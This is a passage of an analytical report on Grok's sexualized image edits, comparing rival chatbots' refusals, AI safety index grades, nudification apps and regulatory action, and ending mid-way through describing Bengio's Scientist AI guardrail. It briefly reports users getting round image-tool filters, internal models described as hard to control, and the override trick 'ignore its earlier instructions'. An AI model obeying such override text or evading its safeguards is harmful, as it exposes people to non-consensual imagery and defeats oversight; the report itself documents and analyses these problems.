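Virginia's attorney general accuses Musk's companies of removing "industry-standard safeguards", which implies that most large developers block such pictures. In the complaint, quoted by Rankin, he also calls Grok a "lagging product", which suggests why xAI would be the exception, since a company that is behind has more to gain from offering what its rivals refuse. xAI replied that it tests its safeguards and adjusts them "as abusers change tactics" (So, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images*).

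The best evidence that competitors were stricter is the Reuters test from January, in which ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every request, while Grok complied with most. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that all three typically added a warning about consent. Meta said its tools would not comply with such requests, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and was monitoring use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply.

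How much a run of refusals proves depends on its length, and The Independent does not give the number of requests each rival received. Suppose a chatbot complies with a share *p* of such requests. The chance that it refuses *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible value of *p* is roughly the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

If each rival received as many requests as Grok (98 over the two rounds), the limit is about 3%. If each received only ten, it is about 26%, still far below Grok's 67% in the second round, so even ten refusals each would be enough to show a real difference.

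But the requests were unusually easy to refuse, because the reporters said openly that the people pictured had not agreed, and sometimes that they were victims of abuse. Grok went ahead despite warnings that stopped its rivals, but the test does not show whether the rivals would have put someone in a bikini if asked without such warnings. Also, six of the nine reporters were men, whereas most of the people targeted on X were women.

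### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades the leading AI companies twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, ranked xAI seventh of nine companies and gave it an F. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June, and the institute averaged the domain grades. The index also gave xAI an F for Current Harms and criticized it over reports that people had used Grok to "nudify people including minors".

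The table compares the July grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which appeared shortly before the surge on X.

| Company | Overall, Dec. 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current Harms, Dec. 2025 | Current Harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
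| xAI | D | F | F | F |

xAI already had an F for Current Harms in December, so that domain does little to explain its fall from fourth place to seventh. Its grades dropped in four others: risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nobody at xAI with defined authority to act when a model crosses one of the company's own danger thresholds. Even with Google DeepMind's C for Current Harms, xAI's overall score would have risen only from 0.65 to a little over 0.9, where a C is about 2. Its problems were evidently much wider than one image editor, which is good evidence for people who blame the company.

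The grades are expert opinions, though, and they don't measure how often each company's tools digitally undress people. The Current Harms grade also covers general safety benchmarks, privacy and military use, and the French company Mistral also got an F there after performing poorly on the benchmarks. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answers the institute's survey, which xAI didn't do this time. One of the reviewers, David Krueger, teaches at Bengio's university.

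Bengio's supporters can use the index as well, since no company scored above C+.

### Bikini pictures from ChatGPT and Gemini

On 24 December 2025, just as xAI was adding its "Edit Image" button to X, news reports on AI bikini pictures were about other companies. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarised a WIRED report that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent. They had been trading techniques in a Reddit thread that has since disappeared. According to Legal Service India, a legal website, WIRED's journalists got similar results from both companies' tools with simple requests, and OpenAI admitted relaxing some of its limits on images of adult bodies.

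WIRED's finding is the strongest evidence for Bengio's view in this comparison, because Google and OpenAI are frontier AI companies and the edits were of the same kind as Grok's. It is also consistent with the Reuters test. WIRED's simple requests probably did not include the woman's refusal, so a filter triggered by such a refusal would have missed them. Google and OpenAI may also have tightened their filters between the two reports.

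An earlier case involved Microsoft. In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of a famous singer spread on X, where one post got more than 45 million views before X removed it. 404 Media found that the images seemed to come from a Telegram group whose members used tools such as Microsoft's Designer and had found ways round its filters. The usual defence about "bad actors" fits this case better than Grok's, but the case shows that a mainstream company's image tool could already cause this sort of scandal two years before Grok's did.

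Nobody knows how many sexualized pictures of real women ChatGPT and Gemini have produced, because they give each picture only to the person who asked for it. Both have more users than Grok, so even a much lower failure rate could produce a large number, though none would automatically appear beneath the woman's own post.

Reddit has removed the threads and banned some of the forums. OpenAI's filters stopped nearly all the sexual requests in its September tests. The 35 state attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January focused on Grok, but the American law firm Kelley Drye (2026) expected them to want the same protections from other AI platforms.

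### Nudification apps in mainstream stores

The abuse also has its own industry. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps eleven kinds of technology that help people make, share or sell AI-generated intimate images. Chatbots such as Grok belong to one of them. The others include the app stores that distribute nudification apps, the social networks that carry their ads, and the services that process their payments.

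Many of these services belong to well-known companies. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google's sign-in button worked on 53. Journalists have also documented thousands of advertisements for such apps on Instagram, which Meta owns.

Early in 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs, either fully or down to a bikini. It put their total downloads at more than 705 million and their revenue at $117 million, of which Google and Apple take a share.

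The 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue are for apps that *can* undress someone, and many people may have downloaded them for other purposes. Revenue averaged about 17 cents per download. Another estimate cited by Ding and colleagues puts the whole undressing-app business at a little over $36 million, so much of the $117 million probably came from other uses. But even if only a small fraction of the downloads were for undressing someone, that would still be a lot of people.

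Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, but in May campaigners said that both stores still offered dozens. This weakens the contrast between xAI and Google in particular, because Gemini refused the Reuters requests in the same month that Google's store was selling apps built to do much the same thing.

Bengio was talking about companies that build the most capable models, so an app store's failure to enforce its rules is a different kind of failure. Ding and colleagues found no study that traces which models the nudification apps use. Some may use a frontier company's model, but the better-documented cases involve free models that anyone can download and modify.

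### OpenAI's adult mode and Meta's chatbots

If competition weakens safeguards across the industry, signs of this should also appear in products unrelated to edited photographs. OpenAI's planned "adult mode" may be one example. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would relax some restrictions and let verified adults have erotic conversations, according to The American Bazaar.

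On 10 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, who had opposed the plan. The campaign group Demand Progress said in a press release, *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), that she had warned that the mode would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. The group presents her dismissal as a company ignoring safety for profit.

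The reported facts do not support so strong a claim. OpenAI dismissed her in January after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, and TechSpot cites reports that the decision had nothing to do with any concerns she had raised. She told the Journal that the accusation was "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. In July, the Future of Life Institute still listed the case as one in which a company's record did not match its whistleblower policy.

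Her warnings matter whatever the reason for her dismissal, because she was responsible for product rules and reportedly thought the protections for children were too weak while the company was preparing to allow more sexual content. But written erotica for a consenting adult is very different from a tool that undresses strangers in images, so adult mode is better evidence of a commercial interest in sexual content than of abuse like that seen on X.

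Meta's case concerns children who use chatbots. According to a January Reuters report quoted by Demand Progress, Meta employees had warned that Mark Zuckerberg "had rejected creating parental controls for the chatbots". Staff were also reportedly working on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18. In the July index, Meta's grade for Current Harms fell to a D-. A reviewer mentioned sexual companion chatbots and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, but listed them separately, so the finding was not necessarily about the chatbots.

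xAI, OpenAI and Meta do have something in common here. At each company, people on the inside reportedly objected to a risk involving sexual content, and management went ahead or refused the safeguard. The reports rely heavily on employees and unnamed sources, and two of the three cases involve no pictures at all. They still make it harder to put the Grok scandal down entirely to Musk's personality.

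### From edited photographs to more powerful systems

Bengio treated the harm as a result of companies building increasingly powerful AI. A week after his interview appeared, *On AI and Children* (2026), a blog post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, pointed out that the first harms of language models were tragic but familiar, not the bioattacks or autonomous cyberattacks that safety researchers had focused on. It also warned that some people "fighting a broader war against AI" find child safety a "useful entry point". That description would be unfair to Bengio, who was answering a reporter's question about Grok. But it is reasonable to ask what we can learn about the newest systems from such an old form of abuse.

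The history gives little support to Bengio's criticism of the industry. In December 2017, Reddit users were making fake nude pictures of famous women with a face-swapping program. By 2019, an app called DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users, according to Ding and colleagues. It could not produce pictures of men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. In September 2023, two months before xAI released Grok, 34 nudification services together had over 24 million visitors.

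Nudification apps did not need a frontier model. Fortune (2023) reported that their growth coincided with the release of several free diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually turning random noise into an image. An analyst at the research company Graphika told the magazine that earlier fakes had often been blurry, while the new ones looked realistic. Researchers who studied twenty nudification websites wrote in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that making a convincing fake used to take expertise or money but no longer does.

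Better AI did make the abuse worse, which is part of what Bengio claimed. The most important improvement was in small, free models that a hobbyist could adapt. *From Celebrities to Anyone* notes that a user could adapt such a model to generate pictures of a particular person from as few as 20 photographs. Ding and colleagues count almost 35,000 modified models for making deepfakes, most of them sexual, on two popular sharing sites, and say the same thing is now happening with free video models. A capability that first appears at a leading company can do most of its damage elsewhere, years later.

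Bengio's defenders have a better reply, that the two kinds of harm involve different technology but share a cause. Competitive pressure leads companies to release products before the safeguards are ready. On this view, the company's reason for skipping the safeguard matters far more than how technically easy it is to undress someone in a photograph, because other companies have the same reason when the stakes are higher.

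There is good evidence that competitors influence how cautious a company is willing to be. The July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they endorse the option of slowing down, but only if other well-funded companies in several countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can check. Each company may sincerely prefer a pause and still keep going because none will stop first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

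However, competition alone does not explain why Grok produced sexualized images. OpenAI, Google and Meta were in the same race, and in January their chatbots refused requests that Grok accepted. Musk also reportedly disliked what he called "over-censoring", which gave him his own reason to loosen the limits. Virginia's complaint suggests a more precise argument, that the pressure to drop safeguards is strongest on whichever company is behind. If so, the problem is industry-wide, because some company will always be behind. But this remains an allegation about xAI's motives, and nobody has yet tested it across companies.

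The phrase "before the safeguards are ready" is also slightly wrong for the images on X. Suitable safeguards existed and other companies were using them, but xAI failed to apply them, even though Grok had refused such requests in May 2025. With the most advanced models, the fear is that adequate safeguards may not exist yet.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI share that fear and no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop.

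This partly supports Bengio's defenders. The worry that safeguards are falling behind is not confined to a badly run company, since Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest overall scores in the July index. Staff who work with the models are also better placed to judge them than most outside critics.

It supports them less well on the rest. The companies had not released the models, whereas xAI had made its image editor available to everyone on X. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If they do, competition will not have pushed them to release these models too early. Anthropic pointed out that holding a model back does not remove every danger, because a system that is hard to control can also do harm inside the company. But that danger comes from AI that resists its makers' instructions, and Grok made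 the images because users told it to.

The scandal may still be useful as an easy test. Blocking most of the bikini edits was cheap and technically simple, so there is little reason to expect a company that failed to do it to manage something expensive and uncertain. This argument is strong against xAI but weaker against Google and OpenAI, whose tools failed in December and then refused the Reuters requests a few weeks later.

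## What regulators and lawmakers did

Rival chatbots' refusals showed that the safeguards missing from Grok already existed. Several existing laws might have forced xAI to use them. On 3 December 2026, the day after an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should "enforce the rules it already has", and she leans towards enforcement. Regulators spent the year investigating X under the old rules while lawmakers in Brussels and London added new ones. On paper, the old laws covered X quite well, but they covered Grok's own app and the smaller nudification services much less well.

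### The duty X already had in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on very large online platforms, including X. According to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. They must report on those risks every year, and must also give the European Commission, the EU's executive, a separate assessment before adding a function with a "critical impact" on those risks.

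The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether it submitted the separate assessment beforehand. The risks include the spread of illegal images, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Because the last two do not depend on whether an image is illegal, X could be in breach over bikini edits even in a country where making them is not a crime.

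Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She concluded that X should have assessed Grok, which comes in three variants, because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X would have trouble disputing this for the @Grok account, which posted its pictures on X. The standalone app is a harder case because people can use it without visiting X.

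The reports were also weak on the risks they did cover. Vergnolle writes that they treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". xAI had given sexualized deepfakes the same rating in the assessment that Canada's Privacy Commissioner later criticized.

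Vergnolle overstates the estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children by treating it as a minimum count of CSAM. Her finding about the reports does not depend on that estimate, and the finding is good evidence for her side of the dispute. The EU already had a rule that required X to consider Grok in advance, but it relied on X to decide what to include in the reports. The Commission, which receives them, could perhaps have asked about the omission sooner, because @Grok had been editing photographs since the spring of 2025.

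If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In early December the investigation was still open, more than ten months after it began. For comparison, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings about scam advertisements on 3 December, in proceedings that had started in April 2024. At the same pace, X would receive provisional findings about Grok in September 2028. The Commission may well move faster, but the company's defence and a final decision would still follow any provisional findings.

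In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for its paid blue checkmarks, which it considered deceptive, and for a lack of transparency. The fine was unrelated to Grok's images. Cook and Chan (2026) note in the Associated Press report *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that it was the first penalty under the DSA and followed a two-year investigation.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, reacted faster than the Commission. It contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, after X had announced its restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

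The British duties resemble the European ones. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official page for the case, lists duties to assess the risk of illegal content and to protect users from it, along with two similar duties for children. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a law firm's summary, adds that a company must update its assessment before significantly changing its service. Letting anyone edit a stranger's photograph in a public reply seems to be such a change.

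Companies have to send Ofcom these assessments only if it formally asks for them, as it explained in *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a request for information. Ofcom may therefore find out that a company skipped an assessment, or did it badly, only after people have been hurt. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Blocking X altogether was less likely, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X under formal UK probe over Grok’s sexualized images*, on the first day of the investigation, that Ofcom was cautious about it.

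The investigation also exposed a gap in the law that better enforcement could not have closed. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction*. dig.watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornographic material. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, though The New York Times had found less than two weeks earlier that people could still make sexual images there in private.

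Early in the year, Ofcom expected to reach a provisional decision in a few months, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. The investigation took nine months to reach the stage before that decision. On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the investigation had reached the stage where Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. If Ofcom thinks X has failed, it must send the company a provisional decision and consider its reply before making a final one.

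Ofcom narrowed the case at the same time. It had found that some people who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and the company then changed its systems to block them, without a ruling from Ofcom. This change does nothing for the women in Grok's pictures. The rest of the investigation concerns illegal content and the way X handles reports and complaints.

### Criminal and data-protection inquiries

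French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January, calling it "manifestly illegal". The Paris prosecutor's office was already investigating X over alleged manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, and widened that inquiry to cover Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. On 3 February investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation.

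Under French law, publishing a sexual deepfake online without consent is punishable by up to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The fine would be trivial for X, so the main threat is that individuals could be charged. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That accusation, which no court has tested, is much more serious than failing to assess a risk because it concerns his intent.

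Two data-protection authorities opened inquiries in February. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is investigating both X and xAI over their handling of personal data through Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built privacy into the product and assessed the impact beforehand. Canada's Privacy Commissioner asked similar questions and had his findings ready by June, but unlike the British and Irish authorities, he had no power to give orders or impose fines.

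The table sets out the main European proceedings.

| Proceeding | Law | Maximum penalty | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, against X | Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | Investigation open since 26 January |
| Ofcom, against X | Online Safety Act | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Deciding since October whether X broke the law |
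| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Three years in prison and €75,000 for publishing a sexual deepfake online | Investigation continuing after Musk missed the April hearing |
| Information Commissioner's Office, against X and xAI | UK data-protection law | 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher | Opened 3 February, no known decision |
| Data Protection Commission, against X | GDPR | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | Opened in February, no known decision |

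Police also pursued users. The Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by 3 March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. This approach was consistent with Musk's statement in January that offenders should face consequences. But investigating each picture separately is far too slow against a tool that was publishing hundreds of thousands of images a day.

### Countries that cut Grok off

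Three Asian governments blocked Grok without waiting for an investigation. Indonesia was the first country to do so, announcing its block on 10 January. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, described non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January.

The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI had promised to remove particular tools that raised child safety concerns. Malaysia restored access after 12 days, once X had added safety measures. Indonesia did so after 22 days, once X had sent the government a letter explaining how it would prevent misuse.

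A government can block a service within days because it doesn't first have to prove what the company did wrong. The companies also made commitments to the governments that blocked Grok within weeks, when no Western regulator had gone further than opening a case. But those governments had little way of knowing whether the new safeguards worked. In Reuters' second round of tests, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, Grok still complied with two-thirds of the requests. Although the tests don't show what users in either country could do, they suggest that both governments accepted safeguards that were not yet reliable.

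A national block also does not stop requests from other countries. Someone abroad could still have asked Grok to digitally undress a woman in Jakarta, and because the governments had blocked Grok but not X, people she knew could presumably have seen the image on X.

Japan's government took a gentler approach, calling in representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January to ask for improvements and hand over written questions. A week later the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said X had not replied. The government could have gone on to issue formal guidance under Japan's AI law, but the law has no penalties for ignoring such guidance. By contrast, X had answered Ofcom, which could fine it, within four days.

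### What the EU's new ban covers

In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban nudification systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant mainly to simplify the EU's AI Act. One of Parliament's negotiators, Michael McNamara, said the ban gave authorities "the tools to act if providers do not address" systems that violate people's rights or dignity, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. In comments on an earlier draft, published by the Council of the EU (2026), one participant had warned against duplicating EU laws "that already regulate this issue".

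The ban has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits selling, launching or using an AI system that produces child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that produce realistic pictures, videos or recordings showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

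Most general-purpose image tools can be made to produce something of this sort, so the law needs a way to tell a negligent company from a careful one. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the conditions. A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market, breaks the law if it built the system for this purpose. It also breaks the law if three things are true:

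1. The design or functions of the system make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get them without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain the lawmakers' intent and list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make the images less likely. In practice, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), a provider may not offer a system in the EU without such protections.

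This is a tougher and clearer test than any that xAI faced in January. If Grok had been producing nude pictures on request, xAI would probably have failed it. The company's own risk assessment had foreseen sexual exploitation, nine reporters repeatedly got sexualized results, and competitors' chatbots showed what the state of the art could do. Blaming "bad actors" would not have helped much, because the law requires providers to take foreseeable misuse into account.

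But the ban covers only depictions of intimate parts, and the typical picture on X was not a nude. The recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae, and exclude "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". An ordinary bikini edit is therefore outside the ban, although some pictures with very small or transparent garments might be covered. The Commission has not yet decided how to interpret the text. It is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

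The ban has another limit that matters for Musk's argument about users. It applies to deployers, the organisations and people who use an AI system, only when they use it to make the forbidden material. Under the AI Act, people who use a system for private, non-professional reasons are not deployers. Most of the people who called on @Grok would therefore fall outside the ban, so they are a matter for criminal law.

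Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The DSA's limit is only one percentage point lower, so its fines were hardly too small to deter X. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A nudification app company with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. It might treat that as a cost of doing business, but an order to withdraw the app would hurt it more.

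### Offences and removal deadlines

In Britain, sharing intimate deepfakes was already a crime when the scandal broke. Parliament had also passed a law in 2025 against creating them, but the government had not yet brought it into force. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its case, ministers said they would do so that week and announced a plan to ban nudification tools.

The offence makes it easier to prosecute somebody who generates a picture and keeps it. The planned ban is meant to address the supply of tools, which the offence does not cover. Meanwhile, Ofcom was adding requirements for platforms. On 9 September, it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading (Ofcom, 2026).

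The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 immediately made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. But it gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, so the requirement to take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request did not yet apply during the surge on X. That requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it.

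The Act's 48-hour deadline would not have helped most of the women on X anyway, because the Act's definition of an intimate picture leaves out the typical bikini edit. The woman in South Carolina who is suing xAI says her picture disappeared on the third day, so even if the law had covered it, the deadline might have saved her only a day. The Act has also played little part so far in efforts to hold xAI responsible. The states suing the company rely on consumer protection law, and the private plaintiffs rely mostly on product liability and other older rules.

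In the spring of 2026, Canadian members of parliament amended a criminal bill to cover AI-generated intimate images and pictures of people who are "nearly nude". They rejected a broader proposal that would have included sexualized or humiliating scenes, such as a woman in a transparent swimsuit or covered in bruises. The line is difficult to draw because a definition wide enough to cover much of what happened on X might also make it a crime to put a politician in a swimsuit as satire.

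### Enforcement or new law

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue for new rules. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

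"Associated" is a broad term here. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time. Another 22 had pages about them on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a person's biography or portrait. Many of the other results were search-engine traces, and the researchers say some may never have led to an actual image. The count is better evidence of how people target women in politics than of how many fakes exist.

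Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's rules fail for three reasons: they address the harm only after it happens, they depend on victims to find and report the pictures, and their strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. The last point is convincing because the sites they searched are small, and many have owners or servers outside the EU, so the DSA does not require them to assess anything. Enforcement against X would not change that. The new ban applies to companies of any size, but a regulator still has to find them.

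Their first reason fits X less well. The DSA did require X to assess a risky new function before launching it. X left Grok out of its annual reports, and nobody had penalized the company for it by December 2026. Shultz and colleagues similarly describe the GDPR as a clear law with poor enforcement. They note that a sexualized deepfake of an identifiable politician uses her personal data with no lawful basis, but that website operators are often anonymous or offshore, and that victims have to get pictures removed from search results one address at a time. Regulators investigating X don't have those excuses, because the company is neither anonymous nor hard to find.

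Even large companies that the DSA covers can be slow to act. Shultz and colleagues report that Google still listed 47 records from a deepfake site more than a month after the authorities seized it. They want search engines to remove every result from a seized domain automatically, and app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve. They also want the new ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of free, downloadable models. The ban probably covers somebody who turns such a model into a nudification app and sells it, but it may not cover the model's original developer if the change took significant technical work.

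Under the new law's recitals, the "first point of entry" for an AI system inside a very large platform such as X is the risk assessment required by the older DSA. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI, can still investigate and punish breaches of the ban separately. But the Commission's first step with @Grok would be to read a risk assessment, the kind of document that had left Grok out for three years. Vergnolle's point is therefore strong for the @Grok account. New rules were more necessary for Grok's standalone app in Britain and for small nudification services everywhere.

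### Objections from Washington

American officials object to the European laws themselves. Musk's charge of censorship had support in Washington from the start, and in January Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X. On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's attempt to annul the €120 million fine at the EU's General Court. Cook and Chan quote Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, who called the fine "regulatory overreach" and accused the Commission of trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction".

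Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and was ready to defend the fine in court. If the judges side with X on jurisdiction, the ruling could also weaken the Grok case, which rests on the same law.

The broader complaint about censorship is not very persuasive here. The fine concerned checkmarks and transparency, not opinions that X had allowed. The Grok investigation is about whether X assessed a risk. Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* explains that Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. The American law is more direct, since it makes a platform delete a particular picture within two days. Critics could still argue that a company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover will delete lawful posts to be safe. That worry is reasonable for political speech but weaker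 for sexualized pictures of strangers.

Political pressure may matter more than the legal argument. Vergnolle describes "intense pressure from the US administration" to scale back enforcement of the DSA, and she thinks if regulators cannot get results in a case involving child abuse images, they will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. Regnier said the Commission was enforcing its laws "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". The Commission announced its findings against Meta in December, so it is still pursuing large American companies, but that case is a poor guide to how it will treat Musk.

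Supporters of international rules see the problem of jurisdiction as a reason to adopt them. Bengio has called for treaties on AI, and OpenAI's Lehane said in Davos that his company supported global standards. They have a decent argument, because X's block on newly generated pictures in January depended on local law, so a woman's protection varied with the location of the person typing the request. Common rules would close such gaps. But the US is defending X in a European court, and governments disagree even about whether a bikini picture counts as intimate, so an agreement that covers the typical Grok image looks a long way off.

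### How fast the law moved

Ofcom's first deadline gave X four days to explain itself, which was very short by a regulator's standards. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. At that average rate, it would have posted almost two million images in four days, including some 800,000 sexualized pictures of women.

The other measures came later still. Indonesia's block began ten days after 31 December, and the Commission's investigation began after 26 days. Ofcom reached its decision phase after 287 days, and the EU's ban took effect after 336. A 48-hour removal deadline is shorter, but it applies to each picture separately and starts only once the victim has found the picture and complained.

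X introduced its first restriction on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), within four days of Ofcom's first contact and no later than the day of Ofcom's deadline. The French government had already gone to prosecutors, and journalists and advertisers were also watching. Official pressure may well have made the company act sooner, though the timing alone cannot prove it. If so, the threat of a penalty worked within days, long before anyone could have imposed one.

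By then most of the pictures were public. The law could have prevented them only if it had worked before the surge. The DSA required a risk assessment before @Grok began editing photographs, about eight months before the surge.

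## Would Bengio's remedies have prevented it?

A risk assessment before launch would have helped only if xAI had acted on it. Bengio's remedies are also meant to work before any harm occurs. In The Guardian, he called for better technical and societal guardrails and for people of moral standing on company boards. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a technical guardrail called Scientist AI, which could check what other AI systems are about to do, and has appointed a board made up mostly of prominent outsiders.

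Neither of Bengio's remedies could have stopped the images on X, because Scientist AI was still a research project and LawZero's board has no authority over xAI. But xAI might have published far fewer of them if it had had a similar check or board.

### How Scientist AI would check a request

Developers train most chatbots to give answers that people like. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system that only estimates how likely things are to be true. One part, the world model, generates theories about what caused the observed data. The other, the inference machine, uses those theories to calculate the probability of a possible answer to a question. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. Bengio and his co-writers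 call the system "non-agentic" because it has no goals and takes no actions.

Before training, LawZero would sort the data into factual statements, such as measurements and mathematical proofs, and records of who said what. The system would then learn that somebody made a claim and estimate separately whether the claim is true. This could help with photo editing, where the user may know whether the person pictured has agreed but the software does not. If a user wrote that the woman in the picture was his girlfriend and didn't mind, the system would treat this as a claim, not as proof of consent. LawZero expects this approach to also weaken familiar tricks, such as telling a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, but says this needs more study.

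To use the system as a guardrail for another AI, a company would write a safety rule and choose a threshold. The check has three steps:

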